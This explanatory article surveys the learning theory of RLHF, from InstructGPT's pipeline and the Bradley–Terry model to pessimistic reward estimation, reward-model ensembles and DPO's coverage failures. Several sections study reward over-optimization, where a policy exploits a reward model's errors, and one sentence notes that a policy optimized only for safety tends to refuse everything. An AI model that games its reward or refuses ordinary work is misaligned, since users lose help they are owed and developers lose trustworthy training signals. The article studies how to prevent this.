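# Learning theory of RLHF after deployment and its effect on practice

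## How RLHF came into use before its guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons of its responses. People, or in some later systems another model, mark which of two or more responses to the same prompt is best, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI brought the method into wide commercial use in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on web text (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

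Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data a learning procedure needs and how close it comes to the best possible result. Theorems about the form of RLHF that language-model developers use began to appear in 2023, after ChatGPT was already in public use. Some justify steps that engineers had settled on by trial, and others support different steps. Determining whether the theorems changed how anyone trained a released model requires knowing fairly exactly what developers were doing before the theorems existed.

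### The pipeline of 2022

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters that OpenAI made from its GPT-3 language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage procedure used to train them.

In supervised fine-tuning, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is a policy, meaning a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. It also serves as the reference policy, because the later stages limit how far the model moves from it.

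OpenAI next trained a separate reward model, with 6 billion parameters, on labelers' rankings of between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million, less the ties, which OpenAI dropped. The model learned to give each response a single score, higher for responses that labelers would favour. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted within one pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt as one unit instead. The number of comparisons therefore overstates the information in them, which matters for any theorem that treats comparisons as independent.

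The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model toward higher scores. This training used 256,000 responses in total. A penalty grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of the reference policy, because a model optimized too strongly for a learned score ends up exploiting the score's errors. In the main version, the researchers also mixed in training on GPT-3's original text to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

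The evidence for all this was experimental. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%, while labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose the reward model's size after preliminary runs in which larger ones were less stable. They wrote that the last two stages "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the current best policy, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models.

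OpenAI trained the models it sold somewhat differently from those the paper describes. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced on 27 January that InstructGPT was now the default on the company's programming interface, and called this the first application of its alignment research to its product. A footnote adds that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* later relayed OpenAI's own description of its models. According to that description, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, and introduced PPO with text-davinci-003. This account is second-hand but consistent with the footnote. The evidence for ChatGPT is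 firmer, because OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that it trained the released model with InstructGPT's methods, including PPO, and went through "several iterations" of collecting rankings and retraining. In the same post, OpenAI attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues".

### From comparisons to a policy

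Both the reward model and the penalty have a simple mathematical form, and nearly all the later theory starts from it. The link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Suppose each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y). Then the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

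If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts even odds that a labeler will prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 1, it gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by minimizing a loss averaged over the pairs from each prompt. Because the predictions depend only on differences in reward, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. OpenAI could therefore shift its scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

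The model is a fairly strong assumption about people. It puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it rules out a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also doesn't distinguish between disagreement among labelers who want different things and inconsistency in a single labeler.

For the last stage, write π₀ for the reference policy and π for the policy in training. The objective is to make

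J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

as large as possible, where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its weight on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason for wanting such a price: a policy that simply maximizes a reward for safety tends to refuse to answer at all.

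This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π⋆/π₀) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. For a single prompt it becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π⋆.

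Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights before normalizing are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to 2.154, and dividing by that gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Other values of β give other compromises:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
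|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the best policy scores log 2.154, or 0.77, on the objective, and the unchanged reference policy scores 0.5. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2, but the divergence penalty is log 10 = 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The policy with the highest reward therefore scores lower here than the reference policy.

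The formula also shows how an error in the reward model can cause over-optimization, in which training lowers the true reward. Suppose people dislike C as much as A, so its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 2. At β = 0.5, the trained policy still answers C two times in three. The policy's average true reward is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At that value, one extra unit of reward offsets up to 50 units of divergence, and practically all the weight in the three-response example would go to C. The penalty is less lax than it looks, since 50 units spread over a response of several hundred words or word-pieces is a small change at each. No one can compute π⋆ for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. PPO moves toward it in small steps and stops at some point, and the extra training on GPT-3's original text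 shifts the target itself. The closed form describes the third stage's target when that extra term is absent.

### The terms of a guarantee

Suppose labelers have compared responses A and B thousands of times but have never seen response C. Their comparisons give a precise estimate of the difference in reward between A and B, but no information about C unless it resembles the other two in some way the learner can use. Theorists use the term coverage for how well the responses in the data represent those that a given policy would produce. Here the data cover a policy that answers A or B but not one that answers C, and more comparisons of A with B would not change that.

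A pessimistic learner uses a low estimate of the reward wherever data are scarce, so its policy avoids C. This suits a learner that has a fixed data set and can't collect more. An optimistic learner uses a high estimate instead, so its policy generates C and labelers can find out whether it is any good. This produces some poor responses in the meantime and makes sense only if new comparisons keep coming in. A learner can also use its current estimate without adjusting it up or down, which is called greedy sampling in this literature.

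Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffices to bring the learned policy within a stated distance ε of the best one. The main content of a theorem is often how this number grows as ε shrinks. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an error bound for a pessimistic learner that falls like 1/√n with n comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times the data.

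Regret is a suitable measure for a learner that keeps collecting data. It is the shortfall from the best policy, summed over all rounds. A learner that falls short by 0.1 on average over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100. If regret grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, a run 100 times as long has ten times the regret and a tenth of the average shortfall. A learner can finish training with an excellent policy and still have a large regret because of its earlier mistakes.

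Nearly every guarantee also needs realizability, the assumption that the true reward (or preference) function is among those the learner can represent. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response, with only the weights to learn, and Xiong and colleagues make the same assumption in their main exposition. In practice, a reward model is a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues note this about InstructGPT but hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis. Their bounds are therefore useful for identifying which quantities matter and which procedures fail however much data they get, but not for calculating how many labels OpenAI needed.

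### What came first

Some of the theory is older than the practice.

- 2009: Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims study the dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to keep its regret low. A long series of papers follows.
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues train agents to play Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play. This is the paper from which most accounts date modern RLHF, although an earlier system called TAMER had already learned from human scores of an agent's actions.
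- 2019–2020: Researchers apply the method to language models, first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which already has the learned reward and the KL penalty, and then to summarizing text. In the same two years theorists publish sample-complexity results for reinforcement learning from comparisons in problems with a small, finite number of states.
- 2021: Aldo Pacchiano, Aadirupa Saha and Jonathan Lee extend this line in *Dueling RL*.
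- 2022: OpenAI deploys InstructGPT in January, publishes the method in March and releases ChatGPT in November. Also in 2022, Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues obtain the first guarantees for learning online from comparisons with general function classes, which allow for very large numbers of states.
- January 2023: Zhu, Jordan and Jiao publish a finite-sample analysis aimed at InstructGPT.
- May 2023: Direct preference optimization (DPO) appears, a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on the closed-form solution above.
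- December 2023: Xiong and colleagues analyse the objective with its KL penalty.

Researchers had proved results about learning from comparisons before OpenAI used it commercially, but those results concern other problems. Many cover only a handful of options, or a table of states small enough to visit one by one, whereas a language model has more possible responses than anyone could list. (Zhu and colleagues credit *Dueling RL* with going beyond tables to linear models, while Xiong and colleagues still class it as tabular.) Work from 2022 on general function classes removes much of the limit on size, but the objective still differed from the one used in practice. Xiong and colleagues point out that theory at the time was about finding the policy with the highest reward, which typically always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The practical objective has a KL penalty, so its best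 policy spreads probability over several answers. In the example above, the first policy always answers C and the second answers C a third of the time. They wrote that a rigorous analysis of the penalized objective "remains open", 21 months after the InstructGPT paper and four years after researchers first used the penalty on language models.

The people who built the RLHF pipeline trace it to earlier experiments. Ouyang and colleagues say they directly applied a technique that others had developed on simulated robots and Atari games and then on summaries. Lambert, who has trained several openly released models, gives the same history of the method and refers readers elsewhere for the wider literature on learning from preferences. Neither account describes bandit theory as contributing to the design, though this doesn't show that it had no influence.

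### Four tests of influence

A company's practice may match a theorem's recommendation even if the theorem did not influence it. Four tests help distinguish influence from resemblance.

If a practice came before a theoretical result, the result can explain or justify the practice but cannot have caused it. Zhu and colleagues presented their analysis partly as a validation of InstructGPT's success. When they recommended pessimism, they noted that developers could implement it through regularization during policy training, "as in Ouyang et al.", which already used the KL penalty they had in mind. Likewise, OpenAI had collected fresh comparisons as the model improved for ChatGPT, before any theorem from 2023 or later supported doing so. Anthropic and Meta also collected comparisons this way.

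Another test is whether a report on a released model credits the result. The strongest credit is to give a theorem as the reason for a choice. A report may also adopt a method from a paper that contains theorems, or merely list the paper among related work. Missing credit is harder to interpret because companies disclose less than they used to. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not published full details of their training, so a lack of credit in their reports is only weak evidence that the result had no influence.

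A theoretical paper usually proposes a familiar training loop with an addition, such as a bonus for uncertain responses or a penalty for responses the data covers poorly, and its proof depends on that addition. If a developer adopts the loop without the addition, the distinctive part of the theory has not reached practice, however often the paper is cited. The Bradley–Terry model did reach practice intact. It is about seventy years older than InstructGPT, and its formula appears unchanged in the loss function. But it describes how people choose, and provides no guarantee about how many comparisons are enough.

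The counterfactual test, whether the developers would probably have done the same without the result, is the hardest to apply because the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence is whether others reached the same method by a different route. Xiong and colleagues describe repeated rounds of DPO as a natural corollary of their framework, but they also acknowledge two groups who arrived at variants of this method at about the same time, one of them by letting a language model judge its own responses. When a method is that easy to reach, a developer who uses it may not have drawn on the theory at all.

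## Estimating a reward from comparisons, and the case for pessimism

In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues bounded the error of a reward model fitted to labelers' comparisons. They also constructed a case in which the fit keeps improving but the policy trained on the reward model stays bad, and proposed using a pessimistic estimate to fix this.

### The error of the fitted reward

In their linear model the true reward is ⟨θ⋆, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ(x, y) is a vector of d fixed features and θ⋆ is the vector of unknown weights. For a language model, the features could be the activations just before the last layer. To keep the formulas short, suppose feature vectors have length at most 1. The weight vector has length at most B, so every reward lies between −B and B.

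For the i-th comparison, let zᵢ be the features of one response minus those of the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ⋆, zᵢ⟩). The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the n observed choices most probable, which is the same as running a logistic regression on the zᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ), where γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−B) + exp(B)),

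and C is a fixed constant. (A further small term appears when the comparisons leave some directions unmeasured.)

The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences over the pairs that labelers compared. Its square is the average of ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, zᵢ⟩² over those pairs, so an error in a direction orthogonal to every zᵢ does not change the norm.

The proof compares the slope of the loss with its curvature. At the true weights, the slope comes only from labeler noise, which averages down to about √(d/n) over n independent choices. The curvature, measured in the same data-weighted norm, is at least γ. Since the fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true ones, their distance from the true weights is at most about the slope divided by the curvature, or √(d/n)/γ. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons to keep the same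 error bound. Zhu and colleagues credit similar earlier bounds for dueling bandits.

The factor γ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins.

| B | Chance that the better response wins | γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

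The last column is proportional to the number of comparisons that the bound requires. Suppose one response is better than another by 5. The worse one wins about once in 150 comparisons, so there is an even chance that it never wins in a batch of 100. A batch with no such wins fits a difference of 10 just as well as a difference of 5, so it shows which response is better but almost nothing about how much better.

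The table overstates the difficulty in one respect. For a single pair compared n times, the textbook variance of the estimated difference is 1/(γn), so the necessary number of comparisons grows like 1/γ. The bound has 1/γ² because its proof takes the worst case for the curvature and, separately, for the noise. The table also understates the difficulty in another respect, because two rewards between −B and B can differ by 2B. The proof accounts for this with exp(2B), but the statement of the lemma has exp(B). It is safest to read B in the table as the largest possible difference between two rewards.

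Most real comparisons are far from this extreme. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6 and a γ of 0.14. But the bound depends on the most lopsided pair the assumptions allow, so it gives very pessimistic numbers even for data like these.

### An accurate fit and a bad policy

The counterexample of Zhu and colleagues has one prompt, four possible responses and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

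| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Labelers compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 in the other. Response 3 is better because its reward is higher by 1, but a labeler still prefers response 2 with probability 27%. When that happens, the only evidence about the first weight favours a positive value, and maximum likelihood raises the weight as far as the length limit permits. In the example, where the limit is 2, the estimated weight is about 1.36 instead of −1.

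The fit still looks good on the data. With 1,000 comparisons, the large error in the first weight adds less than 0.006 to the mean squared error, because only one pair depends on that weight. But a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks response 1 or 2 and falls short of the best response by at least 1. More comparisons of the same kind don't help because they depend only on the second weight, so the average shortfall stays above 0.1 for every n even as the data-weighted error goes to zero.

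The pessimistic method keeps every weight vector that lies within the error bound of θ̂, and judges a policy by the worst vector in this confidence set. For linear rewards the minimum has a closed form. The learner computes the policy's fitted reward and subtracts the error bound multiplied by

‖φ_π − v‖ in the norm of Σ⁻¹.

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the data, and v is a reference vector. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

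With response 3 as the reference, this multiplier in the example is about 1 for response 4 and about √n for responses 1 and 2. The error bound shrinks like 1/√n, so as data accumulate, the penalty on response 4 vanishes while the penalty on responses 1 and 2 stays roughly constant. That penalty is large enough to rule out responses 1 and 2, because their low estimates can't exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1 whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. The policy therefore settles on response 4.

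No labeler saw response 4. It differs from response 3 by (0, 1, 0), just as response 1 differs from response 2, so n − 1 comparisons indirectly measured response 4's advantage over response 3. Coverage in this theorem means that the compared pairs span the features that separate the best policy from the reference. The pairs don't have to include the best policy's own responses, but this works only as far as the linear assumption is right.

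The general theorem bounds the shortfall of the pessimistic policy by a constant times the error bound times the multiplier for the best policy. This holds because a policy's low estimate never exceeds its true reward, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest low estimate. The learner therefore loses at most the gap between the best policy's true reward and its low estimate. The bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover other policies. The same guarantee holds against any comparison policy, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve the dependence on n, d and coverage by more than a constant factor.

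Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, running each sample size 100 times. With more comparisons, the estimation error fell as predicted and the pessimistic policy's shortfall approached zero, but the policy based on the plain fit did not improve.

It is less clear whether this explains over-optimization in real models. Zhu and colleagues connect their example to experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in which true reward rises and then falls during training. In their example, the cause is a lack of data about one feature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) instead treats reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, as a problem of misspecification. If no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces what people want, a confidence set around the best fit may not contain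 the true reward, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rankings of several responses

OpenAI split each labeler's ranking into pairs, but the reward can also be estimated from the probability of the whole ranking. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a labeler first picks the best of K responses, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the order from highest to lowest reward has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.47.

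Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights and that both give good policies when combined with pessimism. Their bounds depend on the number of rankings, not pairs, and assume independence only between rankings, so the overlap between pairs from one prompt is not a problem. In the limit of many rankings, the full likelihood gives estimates with smaller variance. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error for both K = 4 and K = 9 as samples grew, and its advantage was greater for K = 9.

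However, Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood. It contains an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses, and they attribute this factor to a loose proof. The recommendation to use the full likelihood therefore rests on the large-sample result and the simulations. It also depends on Plackett–Luce accurately describing how people rank responses, including how they order those they find equally poor.

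The abstract's claim to "validate the empirical success" of InstructGPT's algorithms rests on these results. They validate one part of the procedure by showing that the split into pairs is a consistent way to estimate a linear reward. But the paper's main theorem shows that training a policy on the plain estimate can fail. Zhu and colleagues reconcile this with InstructGPT's success by arguing that its KL penalty keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. They prove no guarantee for the penalized policy, and they list the analysis of actual policy fine-tuning as an open problem.

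### Beyond linear rewards

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, May 2023) extended the guarantee to general classes of reward functions, which may include neural networks. The method also begins with a maximum likelihood fit, then keeps every reward function in the class that explains the labelers' choices almost as well as the best fit does. It scores each policy by its reward relative to a reference policy, using the remaining function least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score.

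With n comparisons, the shortfall from any target policy is at most

√( c · C² · κ² · log(N/δ) / n ).

Here c is a constant and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function, so κ plays the role of 1/γ. The quantity log N measures the size of the class and replaces the dimension d. For linear rewards, log N is about d times a logarithm, and the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

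The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, of a function's average error in comparing the target policy with the reference to its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. If every ratio is negative, C is zero. When the target and the reference are the same policy, the numerator is zero, and so is C. A learner that uses one of the policies behind the data as its reference will therefore, with high probability, end up no worse than that policy.

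For an unrestricted class of rewards, C can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio between a whole response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. These ratios multiply across tokens (words or pieces of words), so a policy that makes each of 100 successive tokens twice as likely makes the response 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that some dependence on this whole-response ratio is unavoidable without further assumptions. Later work narrows the cases where this result applies. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for preference data that depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions, and on constants for how well preferences identify rewards. For language models, a useful guarantee therefore has to come from structure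 in the rewards, since no data set covers the space of texts.

### What became of pessimism

Exact pessimism is easy to compute only in the linear case. With fixed features, Σ has a few thousand rows and columns, so a computer can invert it. If each of the 6 billion parameters of InstructGPT's reward model were treated as a weight, Σ would have 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for neural networks. Their bound for nonlinear rewards also contains an error that doesn't vanish with more data.

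The version for general classes is harder still. To evaluate a single policy, the learner would have to search all the networks that fit the comparisons almost equally well for the one that rates the policy lowest, and repeat the search whenever the policy changed. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty term, which is feasible in practice.

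The KL penalty does part of the same job. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error from judging a policy by a learned reward. It is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times a coverage coefficient, the square root of the average of (π/π₀)² over responses from π₀, if the labeled responses come from π₀ and the prompts are the same. In the three-response example of the previous section, this coefficient is 1.34 for the best policy at β = 1 and 2.14 at β = 0.5. For a policy that always gives the rarest response it is 3.16. A larger β therefore limits how much the policy can magnify reward errors. Unlike a confidence set, though, the penalty takes no account of what labelers compared. It discourages a rare response just as strongly after 1,000 comparisons as after none. (Later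 theory found that explicit pessimism may be unnecessary when the objective has a KL penalty.)

To estimate uncertainty, researchers mostly used ensembles, which are several reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed of the early experiments. In place of human judges, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, and used them to optimize a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

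They combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and another gets 1.2 from every model. The first response ranks higher by the mean (1.4 to 1.2), but the second ranks higher by the minimum (1.2 to −1) and by the variance-penalised mean with λ = 0.5 (1.2 to 0.68).

The main results, for reward models of 44 million parameters, depended on the optimization method:

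- **Best-of-n sampling.** Here the policy generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over the average single model when labels were clean, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization. The mean did over-optimize with noisy labels.
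- **PPO.** The conservative ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it by themselves. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, at a significant cost in performance.

The PPO result is more relevant to practice, and it favours combining an ensemble with a penalty, which could then be 20 times smaller. However, the judge was a model rather than people, and the largest reward model tested had 1.3 billion parameters. The percentage gains also depend on where the judge's scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry reward.

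An ensemble is also not a confidence set. Five models trained on the same data from the same pretrained network may share an error, and their agreement would then hide it. Taking the ensemble's minimum for each response differs from the method in the theorems, which use a single worst-case reward function for the whole policy. Coste and colleagues say they were inspired by research on ensembles in machine learning generally, which is separate from the work on offline guarantees.

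Memory and computation were obstacles from the start, because each additional reward model has to be stored and has to score every response during training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for seeking uncertainty estimates that need less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes one shared network with several linear output layers and takes the minimum of their scores. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022) as finding that ensembles of this shared kind gave better-calibrated predictions, but that the improvement correlated only weakly with performance on summarization.

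Work since 2025 has kept the principle of pessimism but varied the measure of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) draws on offline reinforcement-learning theory to apply pessimism to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a penalty from the scores of responses that look atypical for the policy. Its experiments compare selection by the reward model, by the penalty alone and by both together as n grows. The method assumes that the reward model misjudges unusual responses, so it also penalizes responses that are unusual because they are better. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) interprets its regularization term as pessimism, showing that the term is equivalent to a worst case over a confidence set if the reward is linear in fixed features, as Zhu and colleagues assumed. Other work has built pessimism into direct preference losses.

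*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) relates the ensemble rules to one another. Its starting point is that a reward model should output a distribution over rewards, because a single score has no principled measure of uncertainty. Robust optimization with a KL constraint then replaces the score r by an effective reward of the form

−τ · log( average of exp(−r/τ) ).

A very large τ gives the mean of the scores, and a very small one gives their minimum. In between, the first two terms of an expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1 at τ = 1, the full formula gives 0.43 and the two-term version gives 0.68, because the full formula puts more weight on the single low score. The paper, from June 2026, presents this as a change to the dominant procedure, which it describes much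 as OpenAI did in 2022.

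## Training directly on preferences and the need for coverage

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the reward model and the policy into one network and trains it directly on the comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method from the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective. Theorists later worked out how much data it needs and when it fails.

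### From the closed form to a loss

Solved for the reward, the closed form reads r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The intractable last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π⋆(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π⋆(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ).

In the three-response example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best policy at β = 1 raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.378 and lowers that of A from 0.60 to 0.279. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.23 for B and −0.77 for A. These values differ by 1, which is the difference in reward between B and A.

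DPO uses the identity in reverse. For a policy π in training, let h(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. If labelers preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss on that comparison is

−log σ( h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) ).

This is the loss that OpenAI used to fit InstructGPT's reward model, except that the policy's log-ratios replace the reward model's scores. Minimizing it requires no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of β · σ( h(x, y₂) − h(x, y₁) ). The weight is 0.5β when h is equal for the two responses and about 0.05β when h is already 3 higher for the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

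The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a task where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

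DPO spread quickly because it took little compute. Developers used it for the Zephyr chat models, and Meta used it for Llama 3. The method rests on an algebraic identity and came with no bound on the number of comparisons it needs. The main theorem of Rafailov and colleagues shows that every reward function can be written, up to a shift for each prompt, as the implicit reward of some policy, so the change of variables loses no generality. They also note that the fitted model is consistent under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, meaning that it converges to the truth with unlimited data. They left open how over-optimization would show up in a method with no explicit reward model.

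### Responses that no one compared

Take again the case in which labelers compare A with B but never see C. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of B's probability to A's. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when that ratio is 1.36, and C's share can be anything:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lowest loss, C dropped | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
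| Lowest loss, C at 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Lowest loss, C at 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The last policy makes C nine times as likely as before, with no evidence to support the increase. If C's true reward is −2, this policy scores −3.5 on the penalized objective, while the best policy scores 0.36. Training can reach different lowest-loss policies depending on where it starts and how the network's parameters link the three responses.

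Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this can happen whenever the reference policy fails to cover some response. They make the strong assumption that DPO's implicit reward is accurate to within a small average error on responses drawn from the reference policy. Some policy that satisfies this assumption still has an objective of minus infinity. In their construction, the implicit reward is slightly too low on every covered response, so the probabilities of those responses add up to less than one. The remaining probability goes to a response that the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. With an error of 0.1 and β = 0.1, that response gets 63% of the probability.

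PPO with a reward model has the same gap in its data, but it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the best policy for it can multiply a response's reference probability by at most exp(2R/β). With R = 2 and β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most 55 in a million. DPO has no such cap, because its loss constrains the divergence only on responses in the data.

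Song and colleagues turn this into two bounds. Write ε for the mean squared error of the reward, explicit or implicit, on the reference policy's responses. DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times C₁√ε, where C₁ is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all policies and all responses. For PPO-style training the bound is C₂√ε, where C₂ is the largest such ratio among policies whose divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. C₂ is never larger than C₁ and can be much smaller. (They call the second kind of training online because the policy generates new responses, although the human comparisons stay fixed.)

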